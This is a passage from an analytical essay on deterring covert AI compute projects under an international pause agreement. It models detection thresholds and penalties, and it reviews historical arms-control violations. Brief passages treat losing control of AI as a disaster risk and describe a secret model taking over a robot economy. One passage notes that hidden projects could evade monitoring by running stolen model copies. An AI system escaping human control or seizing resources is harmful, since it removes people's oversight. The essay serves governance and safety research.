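| *K* | Cost of chips, buildings and staff | 1 |
| *z* | Chance of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI | 5% |
| *D* | Harm from that disaster | 20 |

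The lead is worth 0.4 × 2 × 10 = 8 on average. Subtracting 1 for the cost and 0.05 × 20 = 1 for the danger leaves a *G* of 6. With a penalty of 4, the deterrence threshold is 60%, as before.

The state pays the cost whether or not a lead appears, so *G* can change by a larger proportion than the factors that determine it. If the lead lasted one year instead of two, *G* would fall from 6 to 2 and the threshold from 60% to 33%. If it lasted four years, *G* would be 14 and the threshold 78%. If the project had only a 10% chance of producing a lead, *G* would be zero and the state would have no reason to cheat, even without inspections.

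Money probably matters least to a great power. At the 2025 price, 500,000 H100s would cost about $16 billion. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) studied a US national project that would spend up to $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak. It estimated that the project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents and train a model about two years ahead of the existing trend. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, so nobody could hide it. A secret project therefore has to use far fewer chips, however rich the government is.

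### What 500,000 hidden chips could do

The most detailed public estimate comes from *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out *Plan A*. The scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents, about half of them used for AI research, and the pause takes full effect in 2030. In one branch, China hides 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total. One reader calculated that this hidden project would not reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until about 2044. Astral Codex Ten also puts a decisive advantage more than a decade away, but for a project with 1.5% of the world's compute, six times the share in the *AI 2040* branch.

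The reader was baffled because the scenario's developers would reach superintelligence in 2031 without an agreement, so the hidden project seems to need fourteen years for the last year of work. One author replied that compute drives progress and the project has very little. The authors estimate that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the agreement. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need thirty years to do one year of those laboratories' work, so fourteen years already allows for some help from elsewhere.

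The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in this branch less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. That figure already includes the risk of detection, so using it for *s* would count that risk twice. If the project had a 40% chance of staying hidden, a 10% chance of overall success would mean *s* was 25%. Even at a 10% chance of overall success, the state would benefit on average from trying if the gain from success were more than nine times the loss from failure.

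A commenter on the project's blog objected that China would benefit from the agreement even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. That benefit is a good reason to sign, but it doesn't add to *G*, because China would get the same benefit by complying. It also gives China something to lose if its cheating ends the agreement.

### Leaked algorithms and a late start

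*Plan A* requires laboratories to publish their AI research, so a hidden project could read most new ideas. To limit this benefit, it proposes that regulators steer companies towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a hidden project would gain from the companies' ideas but not from their extra chips.

Some ideas may also be less useful to a small project. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. But 500,000 H100s running for a year at half speed would perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly twenty times Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3, the largest training run when they wrote. The project is small only relative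 to the rest of the world in the scenario, and it could use any technique that works at today's scale.

Data may matter more than published methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP and covered only pre-training, so the ratio could be different for a frontier model. If the ratio holds, an agreement could require laboratories to publish their methods but let them keep their datasets private, and a hidden project using those methods would still miss most of the efficiency gain.

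Critics of the scenario worried about a different kind of leak, a fundamentally more efficient way of learning that would make a small cluster enough. One author replied that such jumps have been rare at compute levels far below the frontier, and that people have long tried to build brain-like systems without success. This is reasonable evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much of the research.

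A hidden project might also want help from the very capable AI systems that *Plan A* allows in monitored data centres. *Plan A* argues that monitoring would make it hard to use those systems for forbidden research unnoticed. A project could avoid this monitoring by running stolen copies of the models, so the estimate also depends on good security at the declared sites.

The starting date matters at least as much as leaks. The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. One of its authors wrote that covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement comes after AI has begun to speed up its own development. The fourteen-year figure assumes that the pause begins a year before superintelligence. If it began six months before, a hidden project working at the same relative speed would need seven years. With three months left, it would need three and a half.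 Governments that wait for unmistakable evidence of danger before signing would therefore sign when cheating is most tempting.

### How the agreement changes the gain

*G* also depends on how fast the agreement lets complying states progress. Suppose a hidden project trains a model with ten times the effective compute available to those states, where effective compute counts both chips and better algorithms. If their effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, they need ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years to match the secret model.

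The first row below assumes that the compute in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, a recent trend that Berg and Ho cite, and that algorithms improve threefold. The other parts of *G* keep their earlier values.

| What complying states may do | Yearly growth | Years to match the secret model | *G* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand compute and improve algorithms | 12× | 0.9 | 1.7 | 30% |
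| Improve algorithms only | 3× | 2.1 | 6.4 | 61% |
| Improve algorithms slowly | 1.5× | 5.7 | 20.7 | 84% |

A stricter agreement can therefore need much better verification, even though the hidden cluster is the same in every row. A stricter agreement also makes the cluster relatively larger. In *Plan A*, 500,000 hidden chips equal 0.5% of the 100 million doing AI research. If an agreement cut those 100 million to one million, the same hidden chips would equal half of everyone else's research compute.

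The MIRI draft would have a similar effect. Over a year, 5,000 hidden H100s could carry out a training run nearly 80 times the size of the largest legal one. But that run would be only about a fifth the size of Grok 3's, and models trained before the agreement would still exist. A secret project could therefore far exceed the legal limit and still produce a weaker model than its rivals already have. Under a very low ceiling, *s* might be small for the first few years and then grow as algorithms improved.

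After *Plan A* came out, one critic asked why governments willing to sign such an agreement would not go further and dismantle the supply chain, destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that print circuits on silicon. A co-author thought this might be as good as *Plan A* or better, but worried that it would make a covert project more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under *Plan A* but might gain a great deal after a shutdown. By 2040 it could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart dragged on.

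The critic was less afraid of covert projects, for several reasons:

- Governments that had destroyed their own factories would genuinely fear AI and might not want to cheat.
- Spies would probably find the project (the critic put the chance above 70%), and other states would then bomb it.
- Chips mostly fail after about five years, and the project could not buy new ones.
- A clever AI would need robots and factories to turn its plans into power, and a world without advanced chips would have few of them.

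The last two points are the strongest. If a fifth of the chips failed each year, only about 54,000 of the original 500,000 would still work after ten years, which would seriously handicap a project that needs more than a decade. The point about robots concerns *v*. A shutdown makes a hidden cluster larger relative to its rivals, but it also leaves less for the cluster's AI to take over. *Plan A* has the opposite weakness, because a huge robot economy would already be in place for a secret model to take over if it surpassed the legal ones.

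The critic's first point is less convincing, because fear of AI affects the level of the ceiling more than the temptation to exceed it. As another participant replied, governments that feared AI would agree on a lower ceiling, but each would still gain by going slightly above it.

### Better algorithms every year

An agreement can hold complying states below a fixed level of capability, but if a cheating state obtains better algorithms as they are developed, its hidden cluster gets closer to that level every year. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster of 500,000 chips would take to match the 100 million research chips of 2029 through better algorithms alone, assuming it gains as much from them as any other cluster.

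| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Patel and Han, model designs and methods only | 24 |
| 1.9× | Patel and Han, with better data | 8 |
| 3× | The estimate Scher and colleagues cite | 5 |
| 10× | Rumours from AI companies that Davidson mentions | 2 |

The scenario's long delay thus depends heavily on regulators holding algorithmic progress down. Slower progress also gives complying states less chance to catch up with a secret model, which *Plan A* tries to offset by letting them add chips. Astral Codex Ten expects the approach to fail eventually, because once academic-grade computers can train a dangerous AI, the two sides can no longer make an agreement that doesn't rely on trust.

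New data from OpenAI suggest that progress may have sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

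This jump would be alarming for a compute treaty if better algorithms explained all of it, but loss also falls when a company trains with more chips, and a hidden project could not copy that. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up pre-training. On this account, the company applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing power it could not exploit before. The jump would then be partly a one-off, though the research behind it would still help a cheat who learned of it.

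The measurements have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small set of held-back data and that a change in how models divide text into pieces may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no such break in trend. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use long outputs.

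Loss also does not measure a large part of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

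For a hidden cluster, this may matter more than the sevenfold figure. A cheat could take a model that somebody else had pre-trained and published, and use all its chips to improve it. The MIRI draft's lower ceiling for post-training addresses this at declared sites, but only detection can address it at hidden ones. Limits on compute could also speed up the search for better algorithms. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies facing a cap on pre-training could use the time to look for better ways to train. Any better methods they published would also help the cheat.

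### Decisive or temporary

All these estimates are based on what each year of a lead is worth to a state. But some writers expect that the first state to have superintelligence could defeat any other, in which case even a short lead would be decisive. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of an open race to be only slightly ahead, yet thinks that controlling the world's only superintelligences for some months could amount to taking over the world.

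Suppose a decisive lead is worth 200 instead of the 20 in the example. *G* is then 0.4 × 200 − 1 − 1 = 78, and the threshold rises to 95%, above the 90% that the IAEA calls a high detection probability. A government that believed a lead was worth this much would be almost impossible to deter with a penalty of 4.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to increase greatly in a very short time, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Both conditions would be hard to meet for a project with a fraction of a percent of the world's compute.

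A leap is most plausible if AI can improve itself faster and faster on a fixed number of chips, since that is all a hidden project would have. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent evidence makes this more likely, because AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a compute shortage holding it back. He still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow research later. A hidden project would run into that shortage first because it has the fewest chips for experiments.

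If progress is gradual, a secret lead is hard to use. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might benefit from less advanced AI mainly by spreading it through the economy, which it could hardly do in secret. A government could use a secret model to design weapons, find weaknesses in foreign computer networks or plan a negotiation, but its rival would notice if it used the model to build a new army. The rival would then no longer feel bound by the agreement, so the advantage would have to be large enough to last after the lead was exposed.

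In *Plan A*, the rival has enough spare computing power to catch up quickly. An unrestricted race would achieve in one year what takes the hidden project fourteen, so the rival's laboratories could match a year of the project's work in about a month once they were running at full speed. Critics of the scenario call this spare capacity "dry tinder" because it could feed a dangerous race if the agreement collapsed. But it also makes a secret lead short-lived, which reduces *G*. After a shutdown, the rival would have to rebuild its factories before it could catch up, so a lead might last for years.

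I find the temporary view more convincing for a small project that starts well before AI can automate research, and much less convincing for one that starts later. But deterrence depends on what the cheating government believes. A few advisers who are sure that the first superintelligence wins everything could raise the threshold from 60% to 95%, even if they are wrong.

### Dangers a cheat would feel

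Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes AI can give a decisive lead has a reason not to race. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. They add that losing control is, in theory, most likely in the sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires. In the formula, *D* therefore grows along with the prize.

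The argument is sound, but its effect depends on *z*, the chance of disaster, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely losing control is. If the prize is worth 200 and a disaster would be an equally large loss, a 5% chance of disaster reduces *G* only from 79 to 69. *G* falls back to 6 only if leaders put the chance of disaster at about 37%, nearly as high as their 40% chance of success, and many governments would not believe that of their own project.

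A state that cheated alone might also feel safer than one in an open race. If it trusted its rivals to comply, it could spend more time on safety. But each extra month adds to the risk of discovery, and a secret project has no outside experts to notice its mistakes.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival could see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and respond with cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even limited nuclear strikes on the data centres. A state could avoid this danger by keeping the project secret, but they think that is probably impossible at the scale required, so a state that hides a cluster is betting that they are wrong. Since a rival can attack only a project it knows about, the risk of war belongs in the penalty *P*, while the risk of losing control remains in *G* even if nobody finds the cluster. The danger of attack would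 be greatest just before the project finished, because a later strike would come too late.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that superintelligence would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled it, which would probably end liberal democracy in the United States. A leader who expected to control it might see this as a benefit, and could decide to cheat even if the harm fell on other people.

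Discovery is the only one of these dangers a state faces when it first diverts its chips. Losing control becomes a serious risk only when the project trains or uses a very capable model, so a government can build the cluster first and decide later how far to go. That makes a hidden cluster attractive as insurance, even to a government that fears superintelligence. Such a government could also aim only slightly above the agreed ceiling. In the example, a project that settled for a one-year lead and faced a 1% chance of disaster would still have a *G* of 2.8, and deterring it would require a detection probability of 41%.

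## Penalties and whether they would be carried out

Discovery deters a government only if something unpleasant follows. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, warning that even a very good inspection system won't deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Brad Roberts quotes the argument at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (2001).

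*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) sorted the possible consequences into four kinds: an outcry in world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He also thought restoration was too weak, because it lets a cheat think "heads you lose, tails we're even". A country that cheats gains if it isn't caught, and if it is caught, it is no worse off than it would have been without the treaty.

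If the only response to a hidden cluster is to close it, the cheat loses only what it spent on the project. In the running example, that loss, *P*, is 1 and *G* is 6, so the deterrence threshold is 6/7, or 86%. Iklé therefore wanted the injured state to do more than restore the earlier situation, and accepted that this would mean a heavier defence burden and a riskier military competition for that state.

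Whether penalties would be carried out is still largely an open question for AI. *How to Catch a GPU*, for instance, leaves aside the institutions that would penalise a violation. The running example assumed that somebody would impose the penalty of 4.

### Severe threats and likely ones

The expected penalty is the chance that a response happens, *w*, multiplied by the damage it does, *H*:

*P* = *w* × *H*

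The figures below are illustrative.

| Threat | Damage if carried out | Chance it is carried out | Expected penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended market access | 4 | 100% | 4 | 60% |
| Sweeping sanctions | 20 | 10% | 2 | 75% |
| Military attack | 100 | 1% | 1 | 86% |

The attack would do 25 times as much damage as the suspension, yet it deters less. To deter equally, the chance of it being carried out would have to rise from 1% to 4%. Deterrence depends on what the cheating government believes *w* to be, so a punisher that fully intends to act will not deter a government that thinks it is bluffing.

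A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the punisher. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares this to pedestrians who cross against the lights and deter lorries by walking in front of them. But the other side has to believe the threat. Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, propose that a government will retaliate if doing so would hurt it less than the combined effect of losing reputation by backing down and forgoing the public approval it would earn by keeping its word. Governments can therefore make a threat more credible by choosing a punishment that hurts them less or by promising it more publicly.

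When several governments must agree on a punishment, their voting rule also affects *w*. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies this for alliances and arrives at a deterrence threshold of the same form as *G*/(*G*+*P*). Suppose five governments would each vote to punish a real violation with probability 70%, independently of one another. They would punish 17% of violations if the vote had to be unanimous, but 84% if three votes were enough. Requiring only three votes also makes wrongful punishment more likely, though not by much in this example. If each government would wrongly vote to punish an innocent state 10% of the time, a majority would do so in about 1% of cases.

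Under the MIRI draft, the governing council would initially consist of the United States and China. If its decisions needed both votes, either country could veto penalties against itself, which could be a serious weakness. To avoid this, penalties between the two would have to follow automatically from a finding of a violation, or each government would have to be free to penalize the other on its own.

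### Six possible responses

The ratings in this table are rough judgements for an agreement between two nuclear powers.

| Response | Cost to the punisher | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agreement's benefits | Loses some of the same benefits | High if suspension is automatic |
| Return to racing | Expense, and the dangers of a race | High while it can still catch up |
| Economic sanctions | Lost trade, quarrels with allies | Low against a major trading partner |
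| Cut off chips | Lost sales, and a rival that builds its own factories | High, but the state may have little access left to lose |
| Sabotage the cluster | Retaliation, and methods that work only once | Moderate |
| Attack the cluster | A war that could become nuclear | Low |

Returning to the race is the most natural response to a violation, because the injured state would do it in its own defence. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a government that discovers a violation in time will restart development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. That risk may be large. In the paper's main calibration, an unrestrained race through the decisive period carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which the paper treats as the upper end of a range starting at 25%. A government that believed the higher figure might prefer to tolerate a small violation.

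In the same model, the threat weakens with time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a state secretly breaks out, the sooner it reaches the frozen frontier. In the paper's example, a follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause but only about 5.7 months after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. That date depends heavily on the assumed costs, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 32. The injured state would also resume with more chips than it had before, so it might recover faster.

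Sanctions have a mixed record. Iklé expected them to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and doubted that the injured country would sacrifice its long-term policies to punish something already done. Roberts is a little more hopeful, and reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, thought sanctions had been instrumental in moving its leaders. But coalitions are hard to build when a violation threatens only some members. Middle Eastern parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, as did East Asian parties in Iraq's. Governments that would lose trade also have a reason to dispute the evidence. A hidden AI cluster might threaten everyone, which would make a coalition easier to build, but few countries could afford to stop trading with either the United States or China.

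Cutting off chips does less harm to the country imposing the penalty and is more precisely targeted. It is feasible because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it could not use those restrictions as a new threat unless an agreement had first relaxed them. Even then, the hidden cluster would keep running on the chips it has, so a cut-off would punish the state without stopping the project.

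### The threat to disable rival projects

Sabotage could stop the project directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers may soon deter one another in this way. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival bidding for superintelligence would disable the rival's project, and because each side expects this, neither would make the bid. The responses, in order of escalation, are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and attacks on other targets.

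The proposal in its simplest form needs no treaty, although Hendrycks and co-authors favour verification and hope the threat of sabotage would push states to accept it. Their main example of a line a rival must not cross is "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. These cover whether a state must cross the line to get what it wants, whether others can monitor and communicate the line, whether the punisher is credibly able and willing to act, how severe the punishment would be, and whether the prospect of punishment affects the target's behavior at all. The paper finds that the line comes too late and is too blurred. Companies improve their models gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack, and once AI is doing the research, there may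 be little time left to respond.

A declaration regime would remove much of this difficulty. An undeclared cluster is a far clearer violation than fully automated AI research, and it occurs earlier. MIRI itself recommends drawing the line earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing power.

The objection about effectiveness is harder to answer. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers who notice interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress more slowly. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding a cluster in time and sabotage then worked half the time,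 the effective detection probability would be 45%.

These examples concern large national programmes. A cluster of 5,000 chips in one building is an easier target once found, though 49 small sites would again be hard to disable together. A delay also has some value, because it gives slower penalties time to take effect before the project finishes.

Iklé's problem of restoration remains even when sabotage succeeds. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote this objection and reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and refusing to back down after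 early, limited attacks would confirm its intentions. They also argue that sabotage, unlike retaliation, needs no public attribution, since the project fails whoever is responsible.

The reply is stronger for open racing than for cheating on a treaty. A hidden project is already burdened by the need for secrecy. A state that joined the agreement also received something in exchange for giving up the project, and it could lose that as well if the other side responds by ending the agreement. Sabotage works best when added to that loss, because it takes away what the state would gain by cheating, while the other penalties leave it worse off.

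A government might not dare to sabotage a cheat's data centre. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the target can deter the saboteur. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that Washington might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja see this ambiguity as an advantage, and observe that no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response. But the ambiguity also protects a cheat's data centre, which is a reason for the agreement to include a right to disable a confirmed hidden cluster.

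The threat may also be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better hardware and algorithms to weaken it by allowing smaller projects, which are harder to find and disable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that the threat requires security at AI projects to be good enough to keep models from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to get in.

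An open attack is more likely than a cyberattack to destroy a cluster, but less likely to be carried out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that the parties to a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This threat might be believable against a country without nuclear weapons. But a leader who attacked China or the United States would risk nuclear war over a building whose output might never matter much. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience reduces *G* instead of raising *P*, because a lead is worth less against a rival that can withstand it.

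### What the agreement itself is worth

The easiest penalty to impose is to stop cooperating. Its strength depends on how much the cheat valued cooperation. Game theorists analyse this with a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice in each period.

Suppose compliance is worth *v* to a state in each period, compared with having no agreement, and a single violation brings a one-time gain of *g*. (The last section used both letters for other quantities.) If the inspector discovers the violation, the agreement ends for good. Let *δ* (delta) be the weight the state puts on the next period relative to the present one. A *δ* of 0.9 means that a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today. The future of the agreement is then worth

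*δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* + … = *δv*/(1 − *δ*)

The state risks losing this with probability *p*, so the prospect deters it when

*p* × *δv*/(1 − *δ*) > *g*

If the agreement is worth 1 a year and the violation gains 6, the result depends heavily on patience.

| Weight on next year (*δ*) | Value of the agreement's future | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | Impossible |
| 0.90 | 9 | 67% |
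| 0.95 | 19 | 32% |

Under this condition, the cheat keeps its gain even when caught. If cheating is discovered in time to take the gain away, losing the future of the agreement becomes the penalty *P* in the basic model. At a *δ* of 0.9, the threshold then falls from 67% to 6/(6 + 9), or 40%.

The weight *δ* has to include the chance that the agreement collapses for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a war over Taiwan. Suppose a government weights next year at 0.95 but sees a 10% chance of such a collapse each year. Its effective *δ* is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the future is worth only 5.9. Even if detection were certain, losing that future would no longer offset a gain of 6 that the cheat could keep. An end date has a similar effect. With five years left and a *δ* of 0.9, the future is worth 3.7 instead of 9, and in the last year it is worth nothing. Negotiators who want a temporary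 pause should therefore attach some lasting benefit to it.

The threat to end cooperation for good is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. After a few years of racing, the injured state would be tempted to negotiate again. If the cheating state expected a new agreement after three years, it would stand to lose only 2.4. But neither side can safely stop racing alone, so a race, once started, may continue even if neither state is trying to carry out the threat.

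All of this assumes that the game continues after a successful violation. A decisive lead would end it, because the winner would no longer need the agreement. Suppose an undetected project is worth 80 on average, as in the earlier example of a 40% chance at a prize of 200, and a state caught in time gets nothing. Complying is worth 9 and cheating is worth 80 × (1 − *p*), so deterrence requires a detection probability above 89%. Raising *δ* to 0.95 lowers this threshold only to 76%, and a patient government might also value permanent dominance more, offsetting some of the reduction. The repeated game is therefore a good reason for confidence only if governments expect leads to be temporary.

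### Punishing a cheat that has already won

A state that finishes its model before anyone finds the cluster may still be punished later. If it has a 70% chance of eventual exposure, and exposure would bring a penalty of 2, the gain from escaping timely detection falls from 6 to 4.6 and the threshold falls from 60% to 53%. Late penalties therefore help deter cheating, provided the punisher can still impose them.

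A successful cheat might be able to prevent that. It could use its model to defend its networks, make up for lost trade or threaten damage of its own. It could also offer to share the technology with countries that refuse to join the sanctions. Each of these lowers *w*, *H* or both when the violation has been most valuable.

The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to doubt the extreme version of this fear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, because the attack would be too complex to test and the opponent could hide, disperse or isolate its weapons. A nuclear power could therefore resist a cheat's demands. But for the same reasons, the injured state cannot force a nuclear-armed cheat to delete a model, and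 the cheat only has to hold out to keep it.

Research on nuclear smuggling shows that a credible threat of punishment can reduce the need for inspections. In *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) modelled a terrorist group deciding whether to hide a nuclear bomb in one of the millions of containers shipped to the United States. They found that inspecting only some containers deters the group if the government can credibly threaten severe retaliation. Without that threat, the government would probably have to inspect every container.

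Shan and Zhuang extended the model so that the government decides after the attempt whether to carry out its threat. Their formulas, applied to estimates from the original study, show what deters the smuggler. A successful attack is worth $3 trillion to the smuggler, acquiring and smuggling the weapon costs up to $1 billion, and retaliation would cost the smuggler $2.98 trillion after a success and $50 billion after a failure. The last column assumes that inspecting a container always reveals any bomb inside.

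| Retaliation the smuggler believes in | Containers the government must inspect |
|---|---|
| None | 99.97% |
| Only after a failed attempt | 98% |
| Only after a successful attack | 95% |
| After either | 27% |

Neither retaliation for successful smuggling nor a penalty for a failed attempt helps much alone. With only the penalty, the possible gain is so large that the smuggler takes almost any chance of getting it. When the two are combined, retaliation removes almost all of the gain, and a modest penalty for failure can then outweigh what remains.

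A decisive AI lead would put a compute agreement in the second row, since the injured state could punish a project it caught early but not one that had succeeded. The numbers don't carry over to compute agreements, because a government has far more to lose than a terrorist group and a compute cluster differs from a bomb. But the same principle applies, so a state that can keep its ability to punish cheating it discovers late, for instance by protecting its nuclear forces and keeping spare chips ready, needs to detect less.

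### Four violations and what followed

Arms control offers several cases in which a government was caught, and they show how slow and uneven the response can be.

| Violation | How others found it | Time to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | An anthrax outbreak in 1979, then a defector in 1989 | About 14 years to the defector's account | Private pressure, an admission in 1992, incomplete inspections |
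| Krasnoyarsk radar | US satellites, in 1983 | About 4 years | Public accusation, stalled treaty talks, dismantling |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War | About 10 years | Forced disarmament and long sanctions |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | US intelligence | About 6 years to a public accusation | Limited sanctions, then the end of the treaty |

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and nobody imposed a serious penalty. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions the next year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors who could settle the matter. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes,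 defected to Britain and described the programme's scale. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they wanted to preserve their improving relations with him. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to visits by British and American experts, but the visits ended within a few years and never covered the main military laboratories.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. Construction began around 1979, and US satellites noticed it in 1983. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States formally accused Moscow of a violation in 1984 but stayed in the treaty. In 1988 it said it could not conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar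 stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the government agreed to take the radar down. It agreed partly because Gorbachev wanted better relations, and partly because the radar was unfinished, so Moscow would lose its investment but no working capability.

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear sites. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at the same complex the inspectors visited. Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far greater powers and a defector told them what to look for. The punishment was heavy, with sanctions that lasted until 2003. But Iraq suffered it after invading Kuwait and losing a war, so the case is weak evidence of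 what would happen to a great power.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and its on-site inspections ended in 2001. According to US officials, Russia began flight tests of the 9M729 cruise missile by about 2008. They said it tested the missile to long range from a fixed launcher and to shorter range from a mobile one so that each test looked legal. The Obama administration raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the violation and had deployed the missile by 2017. The United States then placed trade restrictions on companies involved in making the missile, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia kept its missile and the United States became free to build its own, which is close to the outcome Iklé had described as tails.

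These are only the violations that came to light, but the record would encourage a government planning a hidden cluster. Each violation lasted for years before exposure, while an AI project might take one or two years, and nobody used force in the three cases that involved a great power. Moscow reversed course most clearly over Krasnoyarsk, where the United States discovered the radar before it was operational and held back a treaty that Moscow wanted. A compute agreement could copy this by releasing chips, market access or shared research in stages, each conditional on a clean inspection record. The injured state could then impose the first penalty by withholding the next instalment.

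## What inspection costs the inspected state

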